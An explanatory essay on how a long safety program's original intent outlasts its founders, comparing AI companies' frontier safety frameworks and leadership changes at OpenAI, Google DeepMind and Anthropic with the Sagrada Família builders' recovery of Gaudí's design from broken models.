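# How the Original Intent of a Long Safety Program Can Survive Its Founders

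## What does it mean for a program's original intent to survive?

The original intent of a program is the purpose its founders created it to serve, not the rules and methods they chose. Long programs, such as building a cathedral, running a nuclear navy or keeping an AI company's products from causing a catastrophe, usually outlast the people who start them. Staff leave, money runs out, and new leaders bring their own priorities. The successors inherit the rules, which are written in manuals and contracts, but often not the reasons for them, because the founders knew those so well that nobody thought to write them down.

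A successor who doesn't know the reason for a rule may follow it needlessly long after the danger has passed, or drop it and learn the reason from an accident. The English writer G. K. Chesterton described the second mistake in 1929, in a passage now famous as *Chesterton's Fence*. A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would refuse permission until the reformer can explain what the fence was for, and may well allow its removal after that. He argued, in lines quoted in *Traction Heroes Ep. 6* (2025), that until we know the reason, we "cannot judge whether the reason was reasonable". The advice assumes that somebody can still find out the reason. If the builders of the fence have left and kept no notes, the reformer may only be able to guess.

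### Purpose, rationale, rule and practice

Four layers of a program can each survive or be lost independently. A hypothetical AI lab, for example, promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before it releases the model.

- The purpose is that nobody should be able to start an epidemic with the lab's help.
- The rationale is the set of reasons, recorded or remembered, why the founders chose this rule and rejected others. A lab cannot take back what users have already learned from a model, so a test after release comes too late. The founders also thought about relying on users' reports, and saw that a person building a weapon would not file one.
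- The rule is the promise itself, a sentence on the lab's website.
- The practice is what the testing team does in the weeks before a launch: which questions they put to the model, which biologists they hire, who reads the results and who can delay the launch.

Suppose the founders leave without passing on the rationale for the test. The team still runs it before every launch, but then the lab starts giving early versions to a few business partners months before launch. It is unclear from the sentence on the website whether that counts as release. Anyone who remembered why the test had to come before launch would see that it must also come before the partners get the model.

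Or suppose the practice decays. The testing team loses half its staff and reuses a set of questions from three years ago, on which every model now scores near the top. Researchers call such a test saturated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks and safeguards, lists saturation among the reasons test results can mislead. Everyone at the lab can still recite the purpose and the rule, but they no longer learn anything from the test.

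The purpose can also be lost before the rule. New leaders treat the test as a formality. The team runs it carefully and finds that the model gives real help to a weapon-maker, but the leaders release the model anyway because the lab had promised only to test. (A full version of the promise would have to cover what follows a bad result and define "model", "release" and "help".) Sometimes only the rule disappears. The lab deletes the promise from its website because it now tests throughout training, with outside biologists. An observer who checks the website would think the lab had broken its promise, although the purpose is safer than before.

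### What a frontier safety framework is

In practice, AI companies usually make promises of this kind in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most of these policies rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons, the company tightens its security, restricts access and monitors use in real time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve policies provided for updates, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development. California's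 law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

It is uncertain whether the frameworks reduce risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are still few outside checks on compliance, and that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

A few words in such a document can have a lot of reasoning behind them. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI probably chose 2021 because capable chatbots had not yet reached the public. If testers compared each model with the previous year's tools instead, every model would look like a small advance. An editor who didn't know this might think the year was arbitrary or out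 of date, change it to the current one, and unintentionally remove much of the protection.

### Four ways intent fails

The intent behind a rule is forgotten when nobody still in the organization can explain why the rule exists. The rule may stay in force for years afterwards, so the forgetting is hard to notice until someone asks for an exception.

Intent drifts when people depart from it gradually and nobody openly decides that they should. *Friendly Fire*, by Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, traces a friendly-fire shootdown to "practical drift", which it defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Drift grows when someone takes a shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and colleagues take that as proof that the shortcut is safe. Schulich School of Business' *How Organizations Slowly Change Over Time* describes the best-known case,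 in which NASA engineers accepted increasing risks before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986.

Leaders who know what the program was for may also decide, after open argument, to give up that purpose or rank something else above it. The founders would consider this a failure, but everyone can see it happen.

Finally, intent may survive only on paper, which sociologists call decoupling. Bromley and Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the term should cover more than policies an organization adopts but doesn't carry out. It should also cover policies that are carried out faithfully but no longer serve their goal. The invented lab with its three-year-old questions has the second problem, and an auditor who asks only whether the test took place will miss it.

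Paper survival is arguably worse than open overruling, because an empty promise misleads people. The research group GovAI took roughly this view when Anthropic loosened its own framework in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, in which case openly withdrawing a promise can lower the standard for everybody.

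### Drift and revision

Revision is an open, reasoned and recorded decision to change a rule or a purpose. It differs from drift in how the change happens, not in whether the rule becomes weaker or stricter. A company that openly decides to weaken a rule, and records its reasons, has revised it. Drift can also make a rule stricter, as when staff add checks that nobody requested and others are afraid to remove them.

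Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, shows both how revision works and why people dispute it. The third version no longer committed the company to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) published its reasoning alongside the new text. Karnofsky (2026), who had worked with METR on the original idea and led the rewriting at Anthropic, went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and named three founding goals: to make companies hurry with safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. On this account, a voluntary pause was never a core goal, so Anthropic kept the policy's intent when it changed the rule.

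Many people had instead understood the policy as the company binding itself in advance, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the pattern of weakened pause pledges at four companies, including Anthropic, a "moving goalpost".

A designer's recollection of the original intent is weak evidence on its own when the designer is using it to defend a change they want. Documents from the time are better evidence, and here they partly support Karnofsky. METR's early post on such policies suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals rushed ahead. But it also asked any company using the clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe, and Karnofsky would now tone that language down. Some of the dispute might have been avoided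 if the first policy had marked more clearly which sentences were plans and which were binding commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' promises, urges companies to make this distinction.

Most changes to frameworks get far less explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that without change logs or reasons, outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, commitment by commitment. For eight of the pairs, the company had published its own account of the changes. Zhu judged that for 64 percent of the 392 material changes in those pairs, a reader of the account would not learn that the specific commitment had changed in that direction. In about half of these cases, the company had named the general class of commitment but not the specific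 change. Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies left weakenings unidentified more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52).

Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the texts independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Full and partial announcements were especially hard to tell apart. Still, the finding complicates the Anthropic case. Anthropic explained that revision at length, but Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 58 of its 86 material changes from the company's account. One of the 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A company can therefore be open about the main change in a new version and much less clear about the details.

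A program that doesn't explain a change to outsiders has not necessarily drifted from its original intent. The people who cut a sentence may have argued over it for a month and kept minutes. But a successor who inherits only the published versions knows no more than an outsider, and will have to guess whether the sentence was cut for a reason or by oversight.

A program can change and still keep its original intent. The ancient Athenians preserved a ship that, by tradition, had carried the hero Theseus, and they replaced each timber as it rotted. Philosophers have long disputed whether it remained the same ship. The puzzle is easier for a program, because a program has a purpose. The Athenians are believed to have used the ship for sacred voyages to the island of Delos, and it could serve that purpose with new planks as long as it could make the crossing. In 1655, Thomas Hobbes imagined a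 second ship, assembled from all the discarded planks. If that ship were left in a shed, it would have every original part but make no voyages, much like a program that keeps its founding rules but no longer does its work.

### What the history of other fields can show

Cathedrals, laboratories and safety programs offer centuries of experience with succession, while AI companies have only a few years of it. But the famous examples are a selected sample, because people tend to overlook projects that failed, such as churches that builders abandoned at the foundations.

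Studying only the programs that survived can be badly misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs write down their founders' reasons and 20 do not, and that one in ten survives in each group. Eight of the survivors then have written reasons and two do not. A historian who studies only those ten may conclude that written reasons help programs survive, even though they made no difference.

Accidents distort the record in the opposite way. After a disaster, investigators reconstruct years of small decisions, but nobody does this for a program that drifted just as far and avoided disaster by luck. History is therefore a poor guide to how often a given practice works. It can show that something is possible, and a well-documented case can show step by step how a reason was lost or how someone preserved it. Controlled experiments and comparisons with failed programs are stronger evidence for claims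 about cause.

AI companies also cannot count on the stability that medieval cathedral builders had. Those builders could expect their grandchildren to want the same building for the same worship, and to cut stone in much the same way. Gaudí's church in Barcelona is still being built as a church, though tools have changed a good deal since he died in 1926. Anthropic, by contrast, has published nine versions of its policy in three years. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as a risk under assessment. In the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the company's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. By August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model had neared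 the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

At that speed, keeping to early rules can do damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for lawmakers: acting too early risks entrenching policies that do not work, and waiting leaves society exposed. A cathedral chapter could reasonably protect the plan, but an AI company has more reason to protect the purpose and the rationale, and to expect the rules to change.

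Leaders may change quickly as well. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in November that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, one of METR's twelve companies, had resigned and then been reinstated. Succession at an AI company can come within a few years of a promise, or overnight, and may leave no time for a rule to become custom. One advantage of the short interval is that the next head of safety can usually call the last one to ask what a rule was for, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it, whereas a third-generation master mason could not ask the first about the purpose of a buttress.

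## What has happened to safety commitments at AI companies when leaders changed?

AI companies have dropped some safety commitments after a change of leader, but more often the chief executive who made or approved the commitment was still in charge when the company dropped it. Departures still matter. At OpenAI, the people who cared most about one commitment left after the company failed to keep it, so fewer people remained to object to the next change.

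The order of events is therefore important evidence. The departure of a promise's main defender may have caused the promise to fail, but only if the defender left first. Outsiders often cannot tell which came first, because companies rarely announce when they stop keeping a promise.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. In its announcement, quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI admitted that it had no way of preventing such a system from going rogue. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power that researchers need for experiments, and every other team at OpenAI wanted it too.

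The wording could mean that the team could use a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 chips for four years, or that it would get a fifth of that total spread over four years, about 5 percent a year. Either way, "to date" fixed the amount, so the team's share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could have claimed for years that most of the compute was still to come.

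In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. Goldman (2024) recounted that Sutskever seemed to disappear from view. He and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team and folded its work into other research. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reports Leike's complaint that the company's leaders gave the team too few resources and too little say. Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

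A half-dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised compute. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to Quartz, and the company did not immediately respond to questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. That figure is hard to compare with the promised 20 percent because OpenAI's total compute had probably grown. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike had already written under his own name that his team sometimes struggled for compute, so a shortfall is fairly well established.

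The refusals came before the resignations, and Altman ran the company both when it promised the compute and when it failed to provide it. The decisive leadership change may still have been the one in November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence and two safety-minded directors lost their seats. The public accounts do not date each refusal, so they do not show whether the compute was already missing before the board crisis.

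By August 2024, OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, who said the number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Two months later, OpenAI closed a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

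### OpenAI's mission team and its preparedness chiefs

When its chief technology officer and two other research leaders resigned in September 2024, OpenAI created a safety role and gave it to one employee, Josh Achiam. His job was to keep the company true to its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. His Mission Alignment team had six or seven people, and part of its work was to explain the mission to colleagues. The team was about as close as any AI company has come to employing people to look after its original intent.

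OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after about 16 months. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as routine reorganization at a fast-moving company and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. Six people who each explain the mission as a small part of a different job are much harder to observe than a named team, and their new managers may have other priorities for them.

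The leadership of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has also changed several times. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, led the preparedness team when the company published the first version in December 2023. OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had left the role by April 2025. Altman publicly advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. In the months between, the framework relied on a committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group.

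OpenAI published the second version of the framework in April 2025, at about the time of Candela's move. It made three changes that critics noticed:

- Persuasion, such as using AI to change people's political beliefs, was no longer one of the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle this risk through its other policies and rules for users.
- OpenAI could now relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the rules would not add meaningfully to the overall danger.
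- The company no longer promised to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models, except where it planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's own list of changes left this out.

The second change concerns competition and has no obvious link to who was head of preparedness. The third is more plausibly damage from turnover, since a new team may not know why its predecessors wanted a costly test. But it is equally possible that the people who cut the test knew its purpose and thought it too expensive.

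The framework also continued to work in at least one important case. In July 2025, while it had no preparedness chief, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold for biological risk and turned on the safeguards the framework required, even though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do serious harm. A written rule with a committee behind it can evidently survive some months without a chief. It is less certain whether the reasons behind the rule survive. Scandinaro inherited the framework's 2021 baseline for novices from people who had moved to other jobs, and in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

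### Google DeepMind under its founder

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had negotiated for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and for a ban on military uses. Google never named the board's members. In *Supremacy* (2024), the journalist Parmy Olson reports that the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. The founders spent several more years seeking a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

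A change of leader may have contributed here. Larry Page led Google when it bought DeepMind and handed the job to Sundar Pichai in 2015, so one of the people who made the promise soon stopped running the company. The promise's weakness probably mattered more. The board had no published membership, duties or powers, so nobody outside could tell when it stopped meeting.

Google's pledge on weapons was public and far more specific. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Pichai published a set of AI principles with a list of uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, pointed to a global competition for leadership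 in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. They did not discuss the deleted pledge. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

Pichai was Google's chief executive both when it adopted its ban on AI for weapons in 2018 and when it dropped the ban in 2025. Hassabis, who had sought a ban on military uses in 2014, signed the explanation for the change. A founder can know why a rule exists and still decide that the world has changed too much to keep it.

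A month later, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without the safety report it had promised for significant new models. It called the version "experimental" and published a short report some weeks later. When 60 British politicians accused the company in August 2025 of breaking its word, Google replied that it was honoring its public commitments. The dispute was largely about what counts as a release, as it was for the invented lab. DeepMind's founder was still running DeepMind during this dispute too.

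### The handover of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up daily control of Google DeepMind. He became DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who answers to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

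Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team, so he should know the history of its safety rules better than most successors. But it is probably harder for a senior vice president to refuse Pichai than for a founder with a Nobel Prize, whose resignation would be front-page news.

Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, gives two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. According to Google, he chose to step back, had been handing over duties for a year, and preferred science to management. In the less friendly account, he demanded and won more control in 2024, after Gemini's image generator embarrassed the company. By August 2026, the next flagship model was months late, and Gemini had lost several of its leaders to rivals, including Noam Shazeer to OpenAI.

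Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argued that the change only confirmed what had already happened. In *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a report for a Chinese business site, 赵 quoted Mallaby's view that DeepMind had always meant to solve AGI and then use it to solve everything else. With the first part largely done, in his view, it made sense for Hassabis to turn to the effects on society. If Mallaby is right, Hassabis has followed the original intent to its next stage, but he now lacks daily control over the models that will have those effects.

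The clearest change for safety staff came three weeks later. Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on a Russian technology site, reports that the team tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

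Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together so that they would have more influence over models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind and computing infrastructure, the same number of staff, and support for publishing its research.

Google had given the opposite reason for an earlier move. In April 2024, *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI teams from another research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These may not be the same people as the team that left in 2026, but the reasoning applies to anyone who tests models, because testers need early versions and developers who will answer their questions. King's assurance about access is an attempt to meet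 that need from farther away. The reports of the 2026 move do not explain why being close to the developers had become less important.

It is too early to know whether the move has weakened the team's work. The reports may all come from one original article. Darth Sahara credits Quartz, and both DIGITIMES and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* give much the same details. The reports describe a change in who manages the testers, not in the text of Google's safety framework. King's assurances are specific enough that outsiders could check them in a year by asking how many people the team has, how early it sees new models and how much it has published.

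### Anthropic, where the founders stayed

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its founders were still in charge when it made its largest retreat from its safety commitments. Dario Amodei was chief executive both in September 2023, when the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026, when the third version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. By then another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, was the officer responsible for the policy. So the company's leaders already knew why the rule existed.

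In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous capabilities had often given unclear results, which made it hard to persuade others that a risk was real. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Kaplan told Time magazine that one-sided promises no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

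These reasons deserve serious consideration, though they would also be convenient for a company that wanted to keep selling its products. An earlier and smaller edit is harder to defend. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Eight days before the release, the company narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Changing a rule just before it becomes binding gives outsiders good reason for suspicion, whatever the merits of the new wording.

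But the founders did keep some costly commitments. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment under commercial pressure, Amodei refused a US Defense Department demand to lift the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

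One difference is that the two limits on military use required Anthropic to refuse a particular customer, whereas a pause would have stopped the company's central work while its rivals carried on. Another is whether the leaders still believed in the promise, since founders who stay can protect a promise as long as they agree with it. Amodei still believed in the limits, but Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, no longer thought that a pause by one company would achieve much.

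### What the compliance studies measure

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies, so it covers more than the individual cases that attract attention when something goes wrong.

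They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in words from the original text. A company earned a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it did what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole group discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is decent but not impressive.

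| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

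A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Points can also mislead. Companies that make no images or audio earned full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research in the same year that it dissolved Superalignment. Press reports about missing compute could not lower its score because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published.

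It did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection, a small chatbot company, earned it, partly because they built safety assessments into their pre-launch process. That indicator comes closest to what worried DeepMind staff in 2026, and Google's score on it is worth checking again.

More recent work measures somewhat different things. The Future of Life Institute's index grades overall safety practices, and Zhu's comparison covers what companies promise, not what they do. To learn whether a commitment survived a change of leader, researchers would have to score the same company on the same promise before and after the change.

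### Is a change of leader the cause?

The White House scores allow a rough check on whether new leaders weaken safety commitments. Inflection and Stability AI, which makes image generators, both lost their founding chief executives in March 2024, and each scored 37 percent. Palantir and Scale AI, whose chief executives stayed throughout, got the same score. OpenAI, which had the most public leadership crisis, came first. Sixteen companies are too few to rule out an effect, and the scores partly measure how much a company chooses to publish. But if a new leader usually wrecked a company's commitments, the scores would probably show some sign of it.

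Competition is a better-supported explanation. Google cited it when explaining its new principles, OpenAI included a clause about rivals, and Kaplan mentioned it in his comments on the pause. It also explains why three companies with very different leaders moved in the same direction within about a year. But a company can blame its rivals whether or not they are the real reason, and doing so sounds better than saying it wanted the money. The present race also cannot explain everything, because Google let DeepMind's ethics board lapse in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

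Money is hard to separate from competition, since companies race partly for customers and investors. Superalignment's compute is the clearest case, because OpenAI could not use the team's chips for products. Fortune (2025) described *The OpenAI Files*, a dossier in which two nonprofit watchdogs raise concerns about OpenAI's leaders and its commitment to safety as it moves toward a more profit-driven model. The watchdogs were arguing for reform, so the dossier is better evidence that problems exist than of what caused them. At Google, chief scientist Jeff Dean left on the day of the DeepMind handover to start a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company allows decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest.

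Competition can also prompt a change of leader, so comparing a company's conduct before and after the change can mislead. In April 2026, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Four months later, DeepMind had a new leader, Kavukcuoglu, and within weeks its responsibility team was being moved out. Kavukcuoglu may not have caused the team's move. The pressure to catch up could have produced both changes, and none of the reports identifies who decided to move the team.

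Changes lower down may matter more than changes at the top. Altman, Pichai and Amodei all stayed, while the people who looked after particular commitments, namely Sutskever and Leike, three preparedness chiefs and Achiam's small team, came and went. In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the company's reasons. A chief executive under pressure will usually have some argument for weakening a rule, and somebody has to know the rule well enough to answer that argument. Knowing the reasons for a rule is not enough, though. Leike and Sutskever knew them, but they had no power to make the company hand over the chips, and they lost.

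## How did builders keep to a design across centuries?

Builders have kept to a design for centuries by leaving their successors a model, drawing or half-finished wall to measure, or a craft to practise. Unlike Leike and Sutskever at OpenAI, those successors have often had full control of the work but known too little about what the founder wanted.

The Sagrada Família, a basilica in Barcelona, is an especially useful case because its builders lost most of the founder's instructions in one day, and some of the people who recovered the design have explained how they did it.

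### The loss of Gaudí's drawings and models

The bookseller Josep Maria Bocabella started the church in 1882 and wanted to pay for it entirely with alms, as an act of atonement. His first architect, Francisco de Paula del Villar, left after a quarrel, and Antoni Gaudí took over in 1883. Gaudí concentrated on one façade first so that the project would be harder to abandon, according to Gayne, a journalist who visited the site for a British construction magazine.

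From 1914 Gaudí worked only on the Sagrada Família, and he knew that other people would have to finish it. He preferred modeling to drawing. His plaster models were usually a twenty-fifth or a tenth of full size, and some stood about five meters high, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Stonemasons could often work straight from them. When Gaudí died in June 1926, he left models for almost the whole church. In *Gaudí’s Sagrada Família finally shakes off its ‘incompletable’ tag*, Coego (2026) estimates that only a quarter of the building work was complete by then.

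On July 20, 1936, at the start of the Spanish Civil War, anarchists burned Gaudí's drawings for the Sagrada Família and smashed his models. His successor, Domènec Sugrañes, died two years later. Francesc Quintana, who had worked under both men, took charge, and the team spent about a decade collecting, cataloguing and repairing the broken plaster models. Burry and Burry (2006) report in *Gaudí and CAD* that nobody recovered any of the drawings.

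Building resumed in the 1950s with the Passion façade, which was relatively simple because it was a variation on the one Gaudí had built. The nave, the main hall of the church, was much harder. By 1979 two architects in their late eighties, Isidre Puig Boada and Lluís Bonet i Garí, were running the project. Mark Burry, a young New Zealander who had studied architecture at Cambridge, visited them that year. When he asked what gave them the authority to continue without plans, they showed him boxes of broken plaster.

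The two directors had attended Gaudí's lectures when they were young. According to Barcelona Metropolitan, they told Burry that Gaudí's shapes, which many people thought irregular, followed a complex geometry. They did not know how to turn that geometry into instructions for a stonemason, so they asked him to help. Burry therefore started out knowing from the directors' memories what to look for, and he could use the fragments to check whether he had found it.

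### How to recover a shape from a fragment

According to Ingenia's *Completing the Sagrada Família*, Gaudí designed the whole interior from two shapes. A hyperboloid looks like an hourglass, and a hyperbolic paraboloid looks like a saddle. Both are ruled surfaces, which are made up entirely of straight lines even though they curve. A plasterer can therefore form one by sweeping a straight edge between two guides, and a mason can cut one by working along straight lines between matching points on two templates.

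Each surface also follows a short equation, so a small piece reveals far more about the rest than a piece of a statue would. For a circular hyperboloid, the equation is r² = A + Bz², where r is the distance from the central axis, z is the height above the narrow waist, and A and B are fixed numbers. If a restorer has one broken piece and knows where the axis and waist were, two measurements are enough to find A and B. For example, if the piece is 15 cm from the axis at a height of 9 cm and 20 cm from it at a height of 16 cm, then A = 144 and B = 1. The lost waist must therefore have had a radius of 12 cm, and the restorer can calculate every other missing part in the same way.

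The real fragments were much more difficult. The hyperboloids in the nave cut into each other, some are elliptical, and nobody knew in advance where their axes had been. Burry told Gayne that nine variables govern each surface. (In the general case there are three for its proportions, three for its position and three for its tilt.) He worked roughly as follows:

1. He looked on the fragments for triple points, the places where three surfaces meet. A triple point is easy to locate on broken plaster, and it lies on all three surfaces, so it tests three guesses at once.
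2. He chose trial values for the variables of each surface.
3. He drew each surface as a contour map, like a map of a mountain. Two surfaces meet wherever their contour lines for the same height cross. By joining these crossings he could draw the edge between the surfaces, and where three surfaces crossed he had a triple point.
4. He compared the calculated triple points with the measured ones and with old photographs of the models. If they did not match, he changed the values and began again. By hand, each version took months.
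5. Once the values fitted, the builders could work from the equations. Simply enlarging the plaster would also have enlarged its flaws, since an error of a millimeter on a one-tenth model becomes a centimeter in the building.

After three days without progress, Burry realized that a triple point is like a mountain peak where ridges meet, which gave him the idea of using contours. From 1989 he moved the work to computers. Architects' software could not handle the shapes, so he borrowed programs from boat and aircraft designers. With parametric software, which recalculates the whole design when the user changes one value, a new version took hours and later minutes. Jordi Bonet, chief architect from 1985 to 2012 and the son of one of the old directors, used to say that without the computer the building would have ground to a halt.

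Burry believes that Gaudí made this recovery possible deliberately. In his account, a serious illness around 1910 changed Gaudí from a sculptor who had to supervise every detail into an architect whose system other people could use. Burry spent decades on Gaudí's work, but he is inferring Gaudí's state of mind. The geometry would have helped the restorers just as much if Gaudí had chosen it only for its strength and light.

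### Where the geometry runs out

The equations help much less where no fragment survives. According to Ingenia, the team's working rule is to follow Gaudí's models exactly where they exist, interpret where only drawings or fragments remain, and interpret freely where there is no evidence.

For the upper colonnade of the Passion façade, the team had Gaudí's final drawing only as a photograph, in which the shadows were the only definite guide to depth. It also had a plaster model made in the 1980s by Francesc Cardoner, one of Gaudí's later successors. Burry and Burry found that the model's gable was much taller than the one in the photograph and that the model had a different number of repeated parts. Cardoner may have had good reasons for these changes, but the model didn't show what they were. If the team had treated his model as the original, it would have built his changes into the church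 without deciding to.

Burry and Burry then plotted how the sizes of the parts changed toward the center of the colonnade. The sizes of the prisms in the frieze increased along a straight line, and those of the steps of the gable increased roughly along a parabola. They used these curves as a starting point that the team could replace, which is sensible because several formulas can fit the same few measurements.

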